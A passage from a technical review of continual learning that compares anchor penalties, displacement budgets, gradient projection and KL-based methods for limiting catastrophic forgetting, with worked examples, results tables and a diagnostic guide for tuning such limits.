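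| Rule | Anchors stored | When the anchor changes | When the learner measures importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | One per task | Never | At the end of each task |
| Online EWC | One | At the end of each task | At the end of each task |
| Synaptic intelligence | One | At the end of each task | At every step |
| Synaptic intelligence without boundaries | One | Never | At every step |

### The stability gap

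An anchor penalty does not affect the first step after the data change. Its gradient, λF(w − w*), is zero when the parameters are at the anchor, which is where they are when a new task starts.

The example with A and B shows the consequence, even with the full Fisher penalty that leads to the perfect solution. The error on A is zero at the start, (1, 1), and at the end, (3, −1), but it rises in between. With λ = 1 and very small steps, it peaks at about 0.55, because B's gradient changes only the first parameter, and the penalty changes the second only after the first has moved. Raising λ to 10 lowers the peak to about 0.09. With a learning rate of 0.05, the first step alone adds 0.1 to the error on A, whatever the value of λ.

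De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, found the same pattern in networks. Accuracy on old tasks drops sharply when a new task starts, then partly recovers. They called this the stability gap and found it by testing after every update, which researchers had usually done only at the end of each task.

The main experiments used experience replay, which mixes stored old examples into the new data. On 20 tasks made from 100 classes of photographs, average accuracy at the end was 32.9%. But each old task's lowest accuracy after the network had learned it averaged only 0.5%. Testing only every 1,000 updates raised that average to 3.6%, because infrequent testing misses the deepest drops.

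The gap was wider when consecutive tasks differed more. In a series of three tasks with rotated digits, increasing the rotation between tasks from 10 to 80 degrees lowered the final average accuracy by 6.6 points and the average minimum accuracy from 94.3% to 69.2%.

EWC and synaptic intelligence also showed the gap in tests on split and rotated digits. De Lange and colleagues give the same explanation for replay and for anchors. A network that has converged on the old tasks has almost no gradient on the stored examples, so the new task almost entirely determines the first updates. These methods start to protect the old tasks only after some forgetting has occurred, so some of the old-task performance measured at the end of a new task was relearned rather than retained.

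The drop matters more in online learning than in most of these benchmarks, because a learner that makes predictions while it trains also makes them during the drop. If the data change again before the learner fully recovers, the next drop starts from a lower level.

### A displacement budget: STABLE

A fixed λ applies the same strength whether the network has just begun to move away from the anchor or has almost finished learning the new task. *STABLE* (Li, Coppola and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the strength during training to keep displacement near a budget.

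They first link displacement to wrong predictions. For a classifier, the margin on an example is the score of the right class minus the highest score of any other. Suppose that, close enough to the anchor, a displacement of length r changes each score by at most Cr. The right class can then lose Cr while a rival gains Cr, so

loss of margin ≤ 2C‖w − w*‖

With C = 0.5 and a displacement of 0.1, no margin shrinks by more than 0.1, so every old example whose margin was above 0.1 keeps its prediction.

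Whether such a C exists, and how large it is, depends on the network. Li and colleagues estimated it from measurements at the end of each epoch after three of the task changes. At held-out steps between those measurements, the worst loss of margin stayed below the estimated bound. These checks cover only steps within the budget, and the parameters are outside it early in each task. Loss of margin correlated with forgetting at 0.94 or higher, which is not surprising, since a classifier makes a mistake when its margin falls below zero.

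The learner minimises the new task's loss plus λ(‖w − w*‖² − τ²), where τ is the budget, and changes λ after every step according to the displacement r:

- If r is above 1.05τ, λ rises by 0.03 times the excess of r² over (1.05τ)², plus 0.03 times the average violation so far in this task.
- If r is below 0.95τ, the learner multiplies λ by (r²/(0.95τ)²)^0.03.
- Otherwise λ stays the same.

In one run, τ was 0.203. At a displacement of 0.1, λ falls by about 4% per step, halving in about 18 steps. At 0.6, λ rises by roughly 0.01 to 0.02 per step. When a task ends, the current parameters become the new anchor, and λ carries over.

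The learner sets the budget from the first task, during which there is no limit. It records the squared lengths of the last few updates, takes a fairly high typical value and multiplies it by 100 to get τ². The budget is therefore roughly the distance that 100 unaligned steps would cover.

Li and colleagues tested the rule on a frozen, pretrained image network. They trained only LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to the network, with 0.44 million parameters in total. The system assigns each image to the class whose average features are most similar to the image's. The table shows the accuracy averaged over all tasks at the end of two streams, each with two classes per task. ImageNet-R contains artistic and other unusual renderings of objects, and ImageNet-A-100 contains photographs that are hard to classify.

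| Rule | ImageNet-A-100, 50 tasks | ImageNet-R, 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, no limit | 1.25% | 0.66% |
| Fixed equal penalty, λ = 1 | 56.38% | 38.84% |
| Hard projection, radius 0.03 | 54.61% | Not tested |
| STABLE | 62.34% | 73.12% |
| Training on all tasks jointly | 72.68% | 79.85% |

Random guessing among 200 classes would give 0.5%, so the adapters trained with Adam had lost almost everything they had learned. Resetting Adam's running averages at each task change did not help (0.77%). STABLE also used smaller batches than Adam on these two streams, but the result was similar with equal batch sizes on a stream of 50 tasks from CIFAR-100, another image set, where Adam reached 1.30% and STABLE reached 88.77%.

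Adam's collapse depends heavily on the setting. With prompts (trainable vectors inserted into the network) instead of adapters, Adam reached 68.01% on ImageNet-R and STABLE reached 72.99%. The budget matters most for a learner that would otherwise move very far, and Adam's adapters ended up 5 to 16 times as far from the anchor as the budget allows.

The hard projection moves the parameters back to the edge of a ball around the anchor whenever they leave the ball. It was very sensitive to the radius, and doubling it from 0.03 to 0.06 cut accuracy from 54.61% to 22.57%. The fixed penalty was less sensitive to its setting, and raising λ from 1 to 3 or 10 lowered accuracy by only 4 or 5 points. Li and colleagues chose λ = 1 on ImageNet-A-100 and did not retune it for ImageNet-R, so the penalty's 38.84% there measures how well one setting transfers between streams, not the best that a fixed penalty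 can do. STABLE adjusted itself to both streams by the same procedure. On ImageNet-R, changing the 0.03 in its rule to anything from 0.01 to 0.6 moved accuracy by less than 1.4 points.

Because the anchor moves at every task change, the bound on margin loss covers one task at a time, and the sum of the bounds over 99 changes is far too loose to be useful. In the run with τ = 0.203, the end-of-task displacements were between 0.08 and 0.10. They would add up to nearly 10 units in the worst case, or about 1 if their directions were independent. Average forgetting in that run grew more and more slowly, from 4.15 points after 10 tasks to 8.63 after 50 and 9.88 after 100. The oldest third of the tasks had lost no more accuracy than the middle third.

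The anchor also protected abilities that the stream never tested. CLIP, a network that matches images with text, classifies images of foods with 88.38% accuracy without any training on them. After it was trained on ten tasks of CIFAR-100 images, its accuracy on the food images was 58.68% with Adam and 88.63% with STABLE. An equal penalty needs no data showing which abilities to protect, whereas Fisher values computed on the stream would contain no information about food.

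All of this evidence comes from pretrained, frozen networks with small trainable parts. Li and colleagues leave full fine-tuning, training from scratch and generative models for later work. They also trained for 20 to 50 passes over each task's data, which is far from the one-example-at-a-time setting. *LibContinual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that many continual-learning methods lose a lot of performance when they may see each example only once. STABLE's controller needs many steps within a task to raise λ and bring the parameters back within its budget, so a stream that changes quickly could keep them outside it most of the time.

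### When the good regions do not overlap

An anchor keeps the learner near one old solution, which helps only if a good solution to the new task lies nearby. Suppose a model has one parameter and the old task has the loss w²(w − 4)²/32, which is zero at both 0 and 4. The learner has found 0. The new task has the loss ½(w − 4)². Near 0, the old loss is approximately ½w², so EWC with λ = 1 stops at w = 2, where the old loss is 0.5 and the new loss is 2. At w = 4, both losses are zero. A trust region fixed around 0 and small enough to keep the old loss low contains no good solution to the new task.

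Replaying old examples avoids this problem because it uses the old loss itself rather than a quadratic approximation of it around one point. In the example, gradient descent on the sum of the two losses moves steadily from 0 to 4. Along the way, the old loss rises to 0.5 and then falls, which is another stability gap.

Wang and colleagues combined the two in a learner that minimises the sum of the new task's loss, the loss on replayed old examples, and an EWC penalty around the parameters at the end of each past task. They tested it on diffusion models, which generate images or robot movements by removing noise step by step. The model generates the replayed examples itself, so the learner does not have to store the old data. Diffusion models also allow a Fisher approximation that takes little compute and keeps one dominant direction per task, including how the parameters interact along it,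 instead of the diagonal.

The experiments used two streams of ten tasks. In one, a simulated robot arm learned skills such as hammering a nail and closing a window, with 2,500 expert demonstrations per skill. In the other, the model learned to generate small images from 500 classes, 50 classes at a time. The image score is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. Lower is better. Forgetting is how much a task's score worsened between the end of its own training and the end of the stream.

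| Method | Robot success rate | Robot forgetting | Image FID | Image forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 17.9% | 73.0 | 86.2 | 50.4 |
| EWC alone | 17.6% | 73.7 | 77.2 | 41.2 |
| Replay alone | 85.3% | 8.2 | 53.4 | 18.2 |
| Replay and EWC | 88.3% | 4.4 | 44.5 | 10.6 |

Wang and colleagues attribute EWC's failure on the robot tasks to optimal regions that hardly overlap, but the figures suggest that the penalty restricted the model too little. The model learned the new skills, which an overly restrictive penalty would have prevented, and then forgot them as badly as with no protection. A penalty on one direction per task leaves an 83-million-parameter network free to move in all the others, and the forgetting probably happened there.

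Replay accounts for most of the gain. Adding the penalty improved both main scores by about one and a half standard errors, so either difference alone could be chance. With the tasks in shuffled order, the penalty again raised success, from 85.8% to 86.8%, and lowered FID, from 57.5 to 42.6. The results were less consistent in a sweep of λ on the robot tasks, where success was 85.3% with no penalty, 81.0% at λ = 5, 88.3% at λ = 12 and 84.8% at λ = 20.

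Close to an old solution, replay and the penalty have nearly the same effect, because both gradients are approximately proportional to Fδ, where δ is the displacement from that solution. The gradient on replayed data at first had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the gradient on real old data, but this fell to 0.28 by tasks 8 to 10. The penalty does not depend on the generated examples in this way, so it should matter more as they get worse. With the penalty added, the parameters ended each later task about 7.5 times closer to the anchor than with replay alone, measured along the direction that the first task's penalty protected.

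The combined method's clearest benefit appeared late in the stream. Wang and colleagues counted how many updates it took after each task change for success on the first robot task to return to 90% of its original level. Replay alone and the combined method both needed 50 updates or fewer after each of the first eight changes. After the last change, replay alone needed 8,000 and the combined method needed 2.

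Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes the first task's solution lies near parameters that also suit the later tasks. If the tasks are very different, the best shared solution may be far away, and the anchor then holds the learner back from it.

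## Protecting old outputs instead of limiting distance

How much an update damages old tasks depends on its direction as well as its length. A limit on distance can therefore rule out a long update that harms nothing while allowing a short one that ruins an old task. Several methods restrict the direction instead.

### Curvature and the price of a move

Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, estimated forgetting with a quadratic approximation of the old task's loss, as EWC does. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of that loss at the end of the old task and Δw is the displacement since then,

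forgetting ≈ ½ΔwᵀHΔw ≤ ½λ_max‖Δw‖²

where λ_max is the largest curvature in any direction.

Suppose a network has 1,000 parameters, and the old loss has a curvature of 100 in one of them and 0.01 in each of the others. A move of length 1 raises the old loss by 50 if it changes only the sensitive parameter, by 0.005 if it leaves that parameter unchanged, and by about 0.055 on average if its direction is random. A move of only 0.05 in the sensitive parameter raises the old loss by 0.125, more than twice the average increase from a random move 20 times as long.

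The estimate can be badly wrong for long moves because it ignores everything beyond the second derivative. Still, it tracked forgetting closely on two sets of digit tasks, across networks that differed in learning rate, batch size and other settings. Mirzadeh and colleagues also varied the curvature, using techniques such as dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and a decaying learning rate. On two tasks with shuffled pixels, their forgetting score for the first task was 1.6 when both tasks used the low-curvature recipe and 19.4 when neither did. Using the recipe only for the first task gave 4.8, and using it only for the second gave 12.5. Most of the benefit therefore came from using the recipe on the first task.

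### Removing the harmful part of a gradient

By the interference formula, a small step −ηg changes an old task's loss by about −ηg·g_k, where g_k is the gradient of that loss, so the step raises the loss only when g·g_k is negative. In *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) store some examples from each task and use them to compute g_k for every old task at every update. If any inner product is negative, their method (GEM) replaces g with the nearest vector g̃ that satisfies g̃·g_k ≥ 0 for all old tasks. This constraint still allows old losses to fall, so learning a new task can improve performance on an old one.

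The solution has the form g̃ = g + Σv_k g_k with every v_k ≥ 0, so the learner solves for one number per old task instead of one per parameter. The formula in the GEM paper mistakenly subtracts the old gradients. *A Fixed Version of Quadratic Program in Gradient Episodic Memory* (Zhou and Li, 2021) corrects the derivation.

Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, replaced the separate constraints with one. Averaged GEM computes a single gradient g_ref on a random batch of stored examples from all old tasks. If g·g_ref is negative, it uses

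g̃ = g − (g·g_ref / g_ref·g_ref) g_ref

After the half step on B, the two-parameter model is at (2, 1). The error on A is 1 and A's input is (1, 1), so g_ref = (1, 1). The error on B is −1 and B's input is (1, 0), so g = (−1, 0). Since g·g_ref = −1 and g_ref·g_ref = 2, g̃ = (−½, ½). A step against g̃ raises the first parameter and lowers the second by the same amount, so the error on B shrinks and the prediction on A stays at 3.

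More steps of this kind lead to (3, 0), which fits B but is still wrong by 1 on A. The projection prevents further harm to A but doesn't repair the harm from the half step. It would not have prevented the half step either, because the model fitted A exactly at (1, 1), so g_ref was zero and there was nothing to remove. This is the stability gap again, and smaller steps narrow it. With a learning rate of 0.05, A-GEM ends at (3, −0.9), wrong by 0.1 on A.

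GEM protects the loss on each old task, while A-GEM protects only the average loss across them. Suppose two old tasks have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the new gradient is (3, −1). Its inner product with the average gradient (½, ½) is 1, so A-GEM doesn't change it, and the step raises the second task's loss. GEM changes the gradient to (3, 0). Chaudhry and colleagues point out that GEM's stricter rule can also block steps that would have lowered the average old loss.

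Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tested GEM close to the online setting, with 20 tasks of rotated digits, 1,000 examples per task, batches of ten and a single pass through the data. Final average accuracy was 86% with GEM, 55% with EWC and 53% with no protection. GEM's accuracy also depended on how much the learner stored. On 20 tasks made from CIFAR-100, it reached 48.7% with 200 stored images and 65.4% with 5,120, about a tenth of the training data.

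### Steps that leave old outputs unchanged

*Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2019) stores gradients of the model's outputs on old examples instead of gradients of the loss. The learner first makes the stored gradients orthogonal to one another. It then removes from each new gradient the part that lies along any of them:

g̃ = g − Σ_v (g·v/‖v‖²) v

The output gradient doesn't vanish when the model fits an example perfectly, so the old output is protected during the first step too. In the two-parameter model, the output gradient on A is always (1, 1). Starting from (1, 1), the gradient on B is (−2, 0) and its projection is (−1, 1). Every step then moves the parameters along (1, −1) until they reach (3, −1), and the prediction on A stays at 2 throughout.

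This protection is exact in a linear model. In a network it is only local, as *ORFit* (2022) notes, because the output gradients change as the parameters move. *ORFit* also describes continual learning as a batch version of learning from one example at a time. When learning one at a time, each example with a new direction removes one dimension from the updates that leave old outputs unchanged. After 1,000 independent examples, any further update to a linear model with 1,000 parameters changes the output on at least one of them.

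Null-space methods use less memory because they store directions of each layer's inputs instead of whole gradients. If a layer turns its input x into xᵀW, one example's gradient for W is xδᵀ, where δ is the error signal at the layer's output. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) explains that the update therefore lies in the span of the inputs. A change ΔW preserves the layer's output on an old input x if xᵀΔW = 0. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, one gradient has a million entries, while one input direction has 1,000. If every layer preserves its outputs on old examples, later layers keep receiving the same inputs for those examples.

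Pham, Vepakomma and Horváth (2026), in *Learning in the Null Space*, build this restriction into the parameters. Let I be the matrix whose columns are a layer's old inputs, and let ‖I‖ be the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The singular values of I measure how strongly the old inputs use each direction. The method, NESS, selects directions whose singular value is at most ε‖I‖, puts them in a fixed matrix U, and trains only V in ΔW = UV. For every old input x,

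‖xᵀΔW‖ ≤ ε‖I‖‖V‖

Suppose there are 10,000 old inputs of length 10, so that ‖I‖ = 1,000, and let ε = 0.001 and ‖V‖ = 0.1. Then no old output of the layer can change by more than 0.1, whereas an unrestricted change of the same size could move an output by as much as 1. But the bound grows with the square root of the number of old inputs, and with a million of them it reaches 1, the same as with no restriction. Old inputs are much better protected on average. If the sum of V's squared entries is 0.1², the root-mean-square change over all old inputs is at most 0.001, however many there are. A rare old input is least protected when it lies in a direction that the others hardly use, because NESS may treat that direction as free to change.

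Pham and colleagues compared methods on three streams of image tasks. The table gives average final accuracy and, in brackets, backward transfer, the average change in accuracy on an old task since the network learned it. The EWC and A-GEM rows come from an earlier comparison.

| Method | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | Five data sets | MiniImageNet, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 68.9% (−2) | 88.6% (−4) | 52.0% (−12) |
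| A-GEM | 64.0% (−15) | 84.0% (−12) | 57.2% (−12) |
| Gradient projection memory | 71.6% (−0.3) | 90.6% (−1.2) | 63.6% (−1.4) |
| TRGP | 75.2% (+0.1) | 92.8% (−0.1) | 62.7% (−1.2) |
| NESS | 72.5% (0.0) | 90.2% (−0.6) | 63.7% (+0.4) |

All three methods that restrict directions forget very little. NESS forgets least on MiniImageNet. TRGP forgets less than NESS on the five data sets, matches it on CIFAR-100, and is more accurate on both. Another projection method reached 68.6% accuracy on MiniImageNet with slight forgetting, so the method that forgets least need not be the most accurate. These tests were much easier than learning from a stream of single examples, because the networks had a separate output layer for each task and made 100 or 200 passes over its data.

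### Reusing directions when tasks are similar

A strict null-space rule can block useful learning. Suppose an old task multiplies some feature by 2, and a new, similar task needs to multiply the same feature by 3. Because the old task uses that feature's direction, the rule prevents the learner from changing the weight.

*TRGP* (2022) gets around this with scaling. For each layer, it picks the old tasks that correlate most with the new one and calls them the trust region, which here means a set of tasks, not a ball around the parameters. For the new task, it learns a scaling matrix for each selected task's input directions. In the example, it would learn a factor of 1.5 for the new task, while the old task keeps the original weight of 2. The shared weights still change only in directions orthogonal to all old tasks. The method needs extra matrices for every new task, and applying the right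 ones requires knowing which task an input belongs to.

### Storage, computation and room to learn

The table gives the resources used while learning the twentieth task with the 1.1-million-parameter network that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato used on CIFAR-100. It assumes four bytes per number and, for orthogonal gradient descent, 200 stored gradients per task, as in that method's digit experiments.

| Method | Stored | Extra gradients per update |
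|---|---|---|
| Per-step limit | Nothing | 0 |
| Anchor with an equal penalty | 4.4 MB | 0 |
| A-GEM, 5,120 images | 16 MB | 1 |
| GEM, 5,120 images | 16 MB, and 84 MB for working gradients | 19 |
| Orthogonal gradient descent | 16.9 GB | 0 |

Orthogonal gradient descent also compares each new gradient with all the stored ones. According to *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026), the method's memory and computation are both proportional to the number of stored gradients times the number of parameters.

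Room for new learning also shrinks as tasks accumulate. If a layer has 512 inputs and each task uses up 50 new directions, ten tasks leave 12 directions free. GEM's constraints also accumulate, and *Sequential Learning in the Dense Associative Memory* warns that new tasks may be learned very poorly once there are many old ones. Pham and colleagues could not avoid the trade-off by tuning ε in NESS, which forgot heavily when ε was too large and struggled to learn new tasks when it was too small.

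### Which change predicts forgetting in language models

Nobody can list all of a large language model's old tasks, let alone store examples of each. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) asked whether some quantity measured only on the new task predicts forgetting. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on supplied answers, with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own answers when they are correct. At the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting.

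To find out why, they trained a small network to recognise digits and items of clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell odd digits from even ones. They measured how much it forgot about clothing and, for each candidate explanation, fitted a curve to the forgetting. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

| Change from the original network | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(old‖new) of the outputs | 0.96 |
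| KL(new‖old) of the outputs | 0.93 |
| Total variation of the outputs | 0.80 |
| Parameter change, Fisher-weighted | 0.58 |
| Sum of absolute parameter changes | 0.34 |

The KL divergence predicted forgetting better even though it used only new-task inputs, while the Fisher weights came from old-task inputs. Shenfeld and colleagues also built the set of correct labels closest in KL divergence to the original network's outputs. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which supports the idea that the targets matter more than the algorithm.

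Reinforcement learning keeps a model's outputs close to its old ones because it starts from the model's own answers. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 to two correct answers and 0.1 to a wrong one. Removing the wrong answer and rescaling gives ⅔ and ⅓, with a KL(new‖old) of 0.105. Training the model to always give the second answer would make it equally accurate, but with a KL of 1.20.

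The link was weaker in language models, with an R² of 0.71, and the table's figures for parameter change come only from the small network. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *Retaining by Doing* that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. After training on general-knowledge questions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost 38.5 points on other tasks with supervised fine-tuning and none with reinforcement learning. But the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting across their runs was only 0.52. For a smaller Llama model, supervised training on number puzzles gave a KL about 20 times that of training on general knowledge (797 against 39), but less forgetting (25 points against 35).

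Chen and colleagues also removed the explicit KL penalty from reinforcement learning. This made little difference, except for Llama models learning to follow instructions. They attribute the low forgetting to the training data rather than the penalty, and found that supervised fine-tuning also caused little forgetting if the model generated new training answers at the start of each pass.

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) tested a harder case, where models had to learn new facts from documents. Within each combination of model and document set, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting ranged from −0.55 to +0.54. Each correlation rests on only six data points, so chance alone would produce one at least as strong as these extremes about a quarter of the time. The results don't rule out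 a link, but they show nothing like the regularity in the small network.

They also compare ways of limiting the damage. The table shows accuracy for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned from 5,000 invented news passages. LoRA trains only small added matrices, as in the STABLE tests. DiSC, the method Padmanabhan and colleagues propose, trains the model to predict a sentence as it would if it had just read the sentences before it.

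| Method | Following instructions | Mathematics | New facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80.7% | 49.9% | 15.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 65.8% | 24.5% | 40.9% |
| Fine-tuning with a KL penalty | 69.8% | 27.6% | 40.1% |
| LoRA | 75.9% | 43.5% | 35.6% |
| Fine-tuning, lower learning rate | 76.7% | 45.2% | 36.3% |
| DiSC, learning rate chosen to limit forgetting | 77.7% | 44.3% | 44.2% |

Here the KL penalty helped little, while lowering the learning rate preserved most of the model's mathematics ability and reduced its score on the new facts by less than five points. On a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the penalty did preserve mathematics ability but reduced the new-fact score by seven points, while LoRA preserved as much without reducing that score. DiSC kept old skills and learned more because its training targets were shaped to be close to the model's own outputs, so staying close didn't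 conflict with learning.

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning left more of a 3-billion-parameter model's internal circuits intact but learned the new task more slowly, and that output KL alone did not fully predict forgetting. The inputs on which KL is applied also matter. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), a 2-million-parameter network learned addition, reversal, sorting and modular addition one after another. Using KL to keep its outputs fixed on old data, even data it had generated itself, completely preserved the earlier skills.

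Models also differ in how much protection they need. *CFA* (2026) trained four text-only language models with reinforcement learning and found that the largest drop on any benchmark was 7.2%, while average scores changed by less than a point. Its safeguard, which uses random text tokens in place of old data, therefore had little forgetting to prevent in these models. Forgetting was severe in models that also process images.

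### One KL limit for old and new tasks

A KL limit can hold back new tasks if it applies everywhere. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CRL-VLA*, make this argument for robots whose models turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Let D be √(2 × average KL) between the new policy and the old one, and M the largest absolute advantage of any action. With a discount factor γ, they prove that

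loss on old tasks ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ)² × M_old × D_old

gain on new tasks ≤ 1/(1 − γ) × M_new × D_new

where D_old averages over situations from the old tasks and D_new over situations from the new ones. A single global limit shrinks both. With γ = 0.99 and both M equal to 1, guaranteeing that the old tasks lose at most 1 unit of reward requires D_old ≤ 0.00005. If D_new has the same limit, the new tasks can gain at most 0.005. Both are worst-case bounds, so a looser limit may do no harm in practice, but no single setting can be tight for old situations and loose for new ones.

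Zeng and colleagues penalise KL divergence from the old policy on stored old situations, use PPO's milder clipping on new ones, and keep the old value estimates stable. In one simulated benchmark their method ended with 98% success, against 60% for a baseline that uses stored examples to constrain gradients. The same version reached 66% in a second benchmark, where another version of their method did best with 74% and a model with no protection reached 62%. The unprotected model had hardly forgotten anything there, so the second result is weak evidence about retention. A moderate KL weight worked best, because stronger penalties reduced adaptation and weaker ones let the policy drift.

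### The case for limiting distance anyway

A direction that leaves old outputs nearly unchanged over a short move can still change them a lot over a long one. Consider a network with output a·b·x at a = b = 1, and let the old input be x = 1. The output gradient is (1, 1), so the direction (1, −1) is orthogonal to it. Moving each parameter a distance s along this direction gives an output of (1 + s)(1 − s) = 1 − s², which is 0.99 at s = 0.1 but zero at s = 1. *PLATE* (2026) bounds the worst-case forgetting for a restricted set of directions by half the largest curvature within that set, times the squared distance. In the example with 1,000 parameters, barring movement in the sensitive one cuts the worst case at distance 1 from 50 to 0.005, but the worst case still grows with the squared distance. NESS likewise needs weight decay to keep V small.

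A distance limit also protects abilities that nobody thought to store examples of, as STABLE's equal penalty did for CLIP's knowledge of food. Mirzadeh and colleagues' bound holds in every direction, so a learner can use it without knowing which parameters are sensitive, if it has some estimate of the largest curvature. But the limit also rules out safe changes. To keep forgetting below 0.125 in the 1,000-parameter example, the radius must be 0.05, although the learner could safely move 5 units in the insensitive parameters.

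A learner with a few stored examples can both protect old outputs and limit distance. It first projects the gradient to be orthogonal to the old gradients, then shortens the step if it exceeds the radius. Shortening doesn't change the step's direction, so the step remains orthogonal, and it is short enough for the first-order calculation to hold.

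## Checking whether the limit is too tight or too loose

The setting of any limit is a guess until someone measures how the learner behaves with it. One way to check the setting is to take four measurements of the learner, compare them with three reference runs, and decide whether to tighten the limit, loosen it or look for another fault.

### Four measurements

Let a(k, j) be the learner's accuracy on held-out examples of task j just after it finishes task k. Let u(j) be the accuracy that a learner without a limit reaches on task j at the end of task j, and let T be the number of tasks so far.

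- Online accuracy = the share of examples that the learner predicts correctly before it updates on them
- Final average accuracy = (1/T) Σ a(T, j)
- Average forgetting = (1/(T − 1)) Σ (a(j, j) − a(T, j)), summed over all tasks but the last
- Adaptation gap = (1/T) Σ (u(j) − a(j, j))

Here is an invented example with three tasks of equal length.

| Measurement | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
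| Accuracy after task 1 | 90% | | |
| Accuracy after task 2 | 86% | 80% | |
| Accuracy after task 3 | 84% | 78% | 70% |
| No limit, at the end of each task | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Online accuracy during the task | 75% | 62% | 50% |

With the limit, final average accuracy is 77.3%, average forgetting is 4 points, the adaptation gap is 11 points and online accuracy averages 62.3%. If the learner without a limit ends at 40%, 55% and 90% on the three tasks, its final average is 61.7% and its forgetting is 44 points, so the limit is worth having. But the adaptation gap grew from 2 points on task 1 to 20 on task 3, which the averages partly hide. Low forgetting can also come from learning little. The limited learner lost only 2 points on task 2, but it had started 11 points behind.

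*Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (Kumar, Marklund and Van Roy, 2023) computes online accuracy for each task and treats a drop from one task to the next as loss of plasticity, provided the tasks are equally hard. If the stream has no marked tasks, blocks of 10,000 examples can take their place, and holding back one example in 50 gives each block a test set of 200.

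### Testing between the ends of tasks

Testing only at the end of each task misses the stability gap, the temporary drop in old-task accuracy after the data changes. Suppose accuracy on task 1 falls from 90% to 50% for 200 updates and recovers to 86% by the time task 2 ends. The end-of-task tests would show a loss of 4 points, but a user who sent task 1 questions during those updates would get wrong answers half the time.

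It is therefore worth testing after each of the first few hundred updates following a change and recording the lowest accuracy. However, the lowest of many readings exaggerates the drop. With 200 test examples and a true accuracy of 85%, a reading is typically off by 2.5 points, and the lowest of 100 readings, each on fresh examples, would be about 6 points too low by chance.

Li and colleagues point out in *LibContinual* that a single pass through the data can also cause forgetting within a task, because later batches overwrite what the model learned from earlier ones. Average forgetting misses this because a(j, j) is measured after the forgetting has happened. Comparing online accuracy on the early batches with test accuracy on similar examples at the end of the task can reveal it.

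### Three reference runs

The first run removes the limit and changes nothing else. It gives the u(j) in the adaptation gap, and comparing its forgetting with that of the limited run shows how much the limit protects earlier learning. The second run trains jointly on all the data so far, which estimates what the model could achieve without having to learn in sequence. If this run also does badly on some tasks, the tasks conflict or the model is too small, and no limit will help. The third run trains a newly initialized network on only the newest data. If it learns that data better than the old network does with the same number of updates, the old network's earlier training is hindering its learning.

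These runs need the same data order and the same treatment of the optimiser's memory. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, recommend reporting whether each run kept or reset that memory when a new phase began. Adam usually multiplies its running average of squared gradients by 0.999 at each step, so a past gradient's contribution halves after about 690 updates. If one run clears this average and the other keeps it, the resulting difference could be mistaken for an effect of the limit.

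| Symptom | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Old accuracy falls and new accuracy matches the run without a limit | Limit too loose | Tighten it, or replay old examples |
| Old accuracy falls although every step is short | Many small steps in one direction | Limit displacement from an anchor |
| Old accuracy drops after each change, then recovers | Early steps after a change have no protection | Shorten those steps or protect old outputs directly |
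| Old accuracy holds, new accuracy is poor, and a looser limit fixes it | Limit too tight | Loosen it, or let old protection fade |
| New accuracy is poor with any limit, but a fresh network learns well | Loss of plasticity | Reinitialise part of the network |
| The fresh network also does badly on the new data | Harder or noisier data | Leave the limit alone |
| Joint training does badly on some tasks | Conflicting tasks or a small model | Add an input that identifies the task, or enlarge the model |
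| Online accuracy is poor on unchanging data and a tighter limit improves it | The learner follows noise | Tighten the limit |

### Slow learning or loss of plasticity?

A tight limit and a loss of plasticity both cause poor accuracy on new tasks. You can tell them apart by copying the network, loosening the limit on the copy, and training the copy and a fresh network on the same new data.

Rosseau, Müller and Nowé (2026), in *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry*, define plasticity in a way that suits this test. It is the fraction of the avoidable loss that a given number of updates removes, averaged over possible tasks:

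ρ = 1 − (loss after the updates − best achievable loss) / (loss before − best achievable loss)

Suppose the best achievable loss is zero. With the current limit, 1,000 updates take the loss from 2.0 to 1.5, so ρ is 0.25. A fresh network goes from 2.3 to 0.2, so its ρ is 0.91. If the copy with the looser limit reaches 0.3, its ρ is 0.85 and the current limit is too tight. If it reaches only 1.4, its ρ is 0.30 and the network has probably lost plasticity.

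Accuracy can stay steady even when the limit is too tight or too loose. Kumar and colleagues chose each method's settings by its online accuracy over the whole stream. For the unprotected network, this sometimes meant a small learning rate, which caused little loss of plasticity but still gave relatively poor performance.

The copy may fail to fit the new training data, or it may fit them and then do badly on held-out examples. It also matters which of these happens, because a remedy for the first may do little for the second. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) tests the two failures separately.

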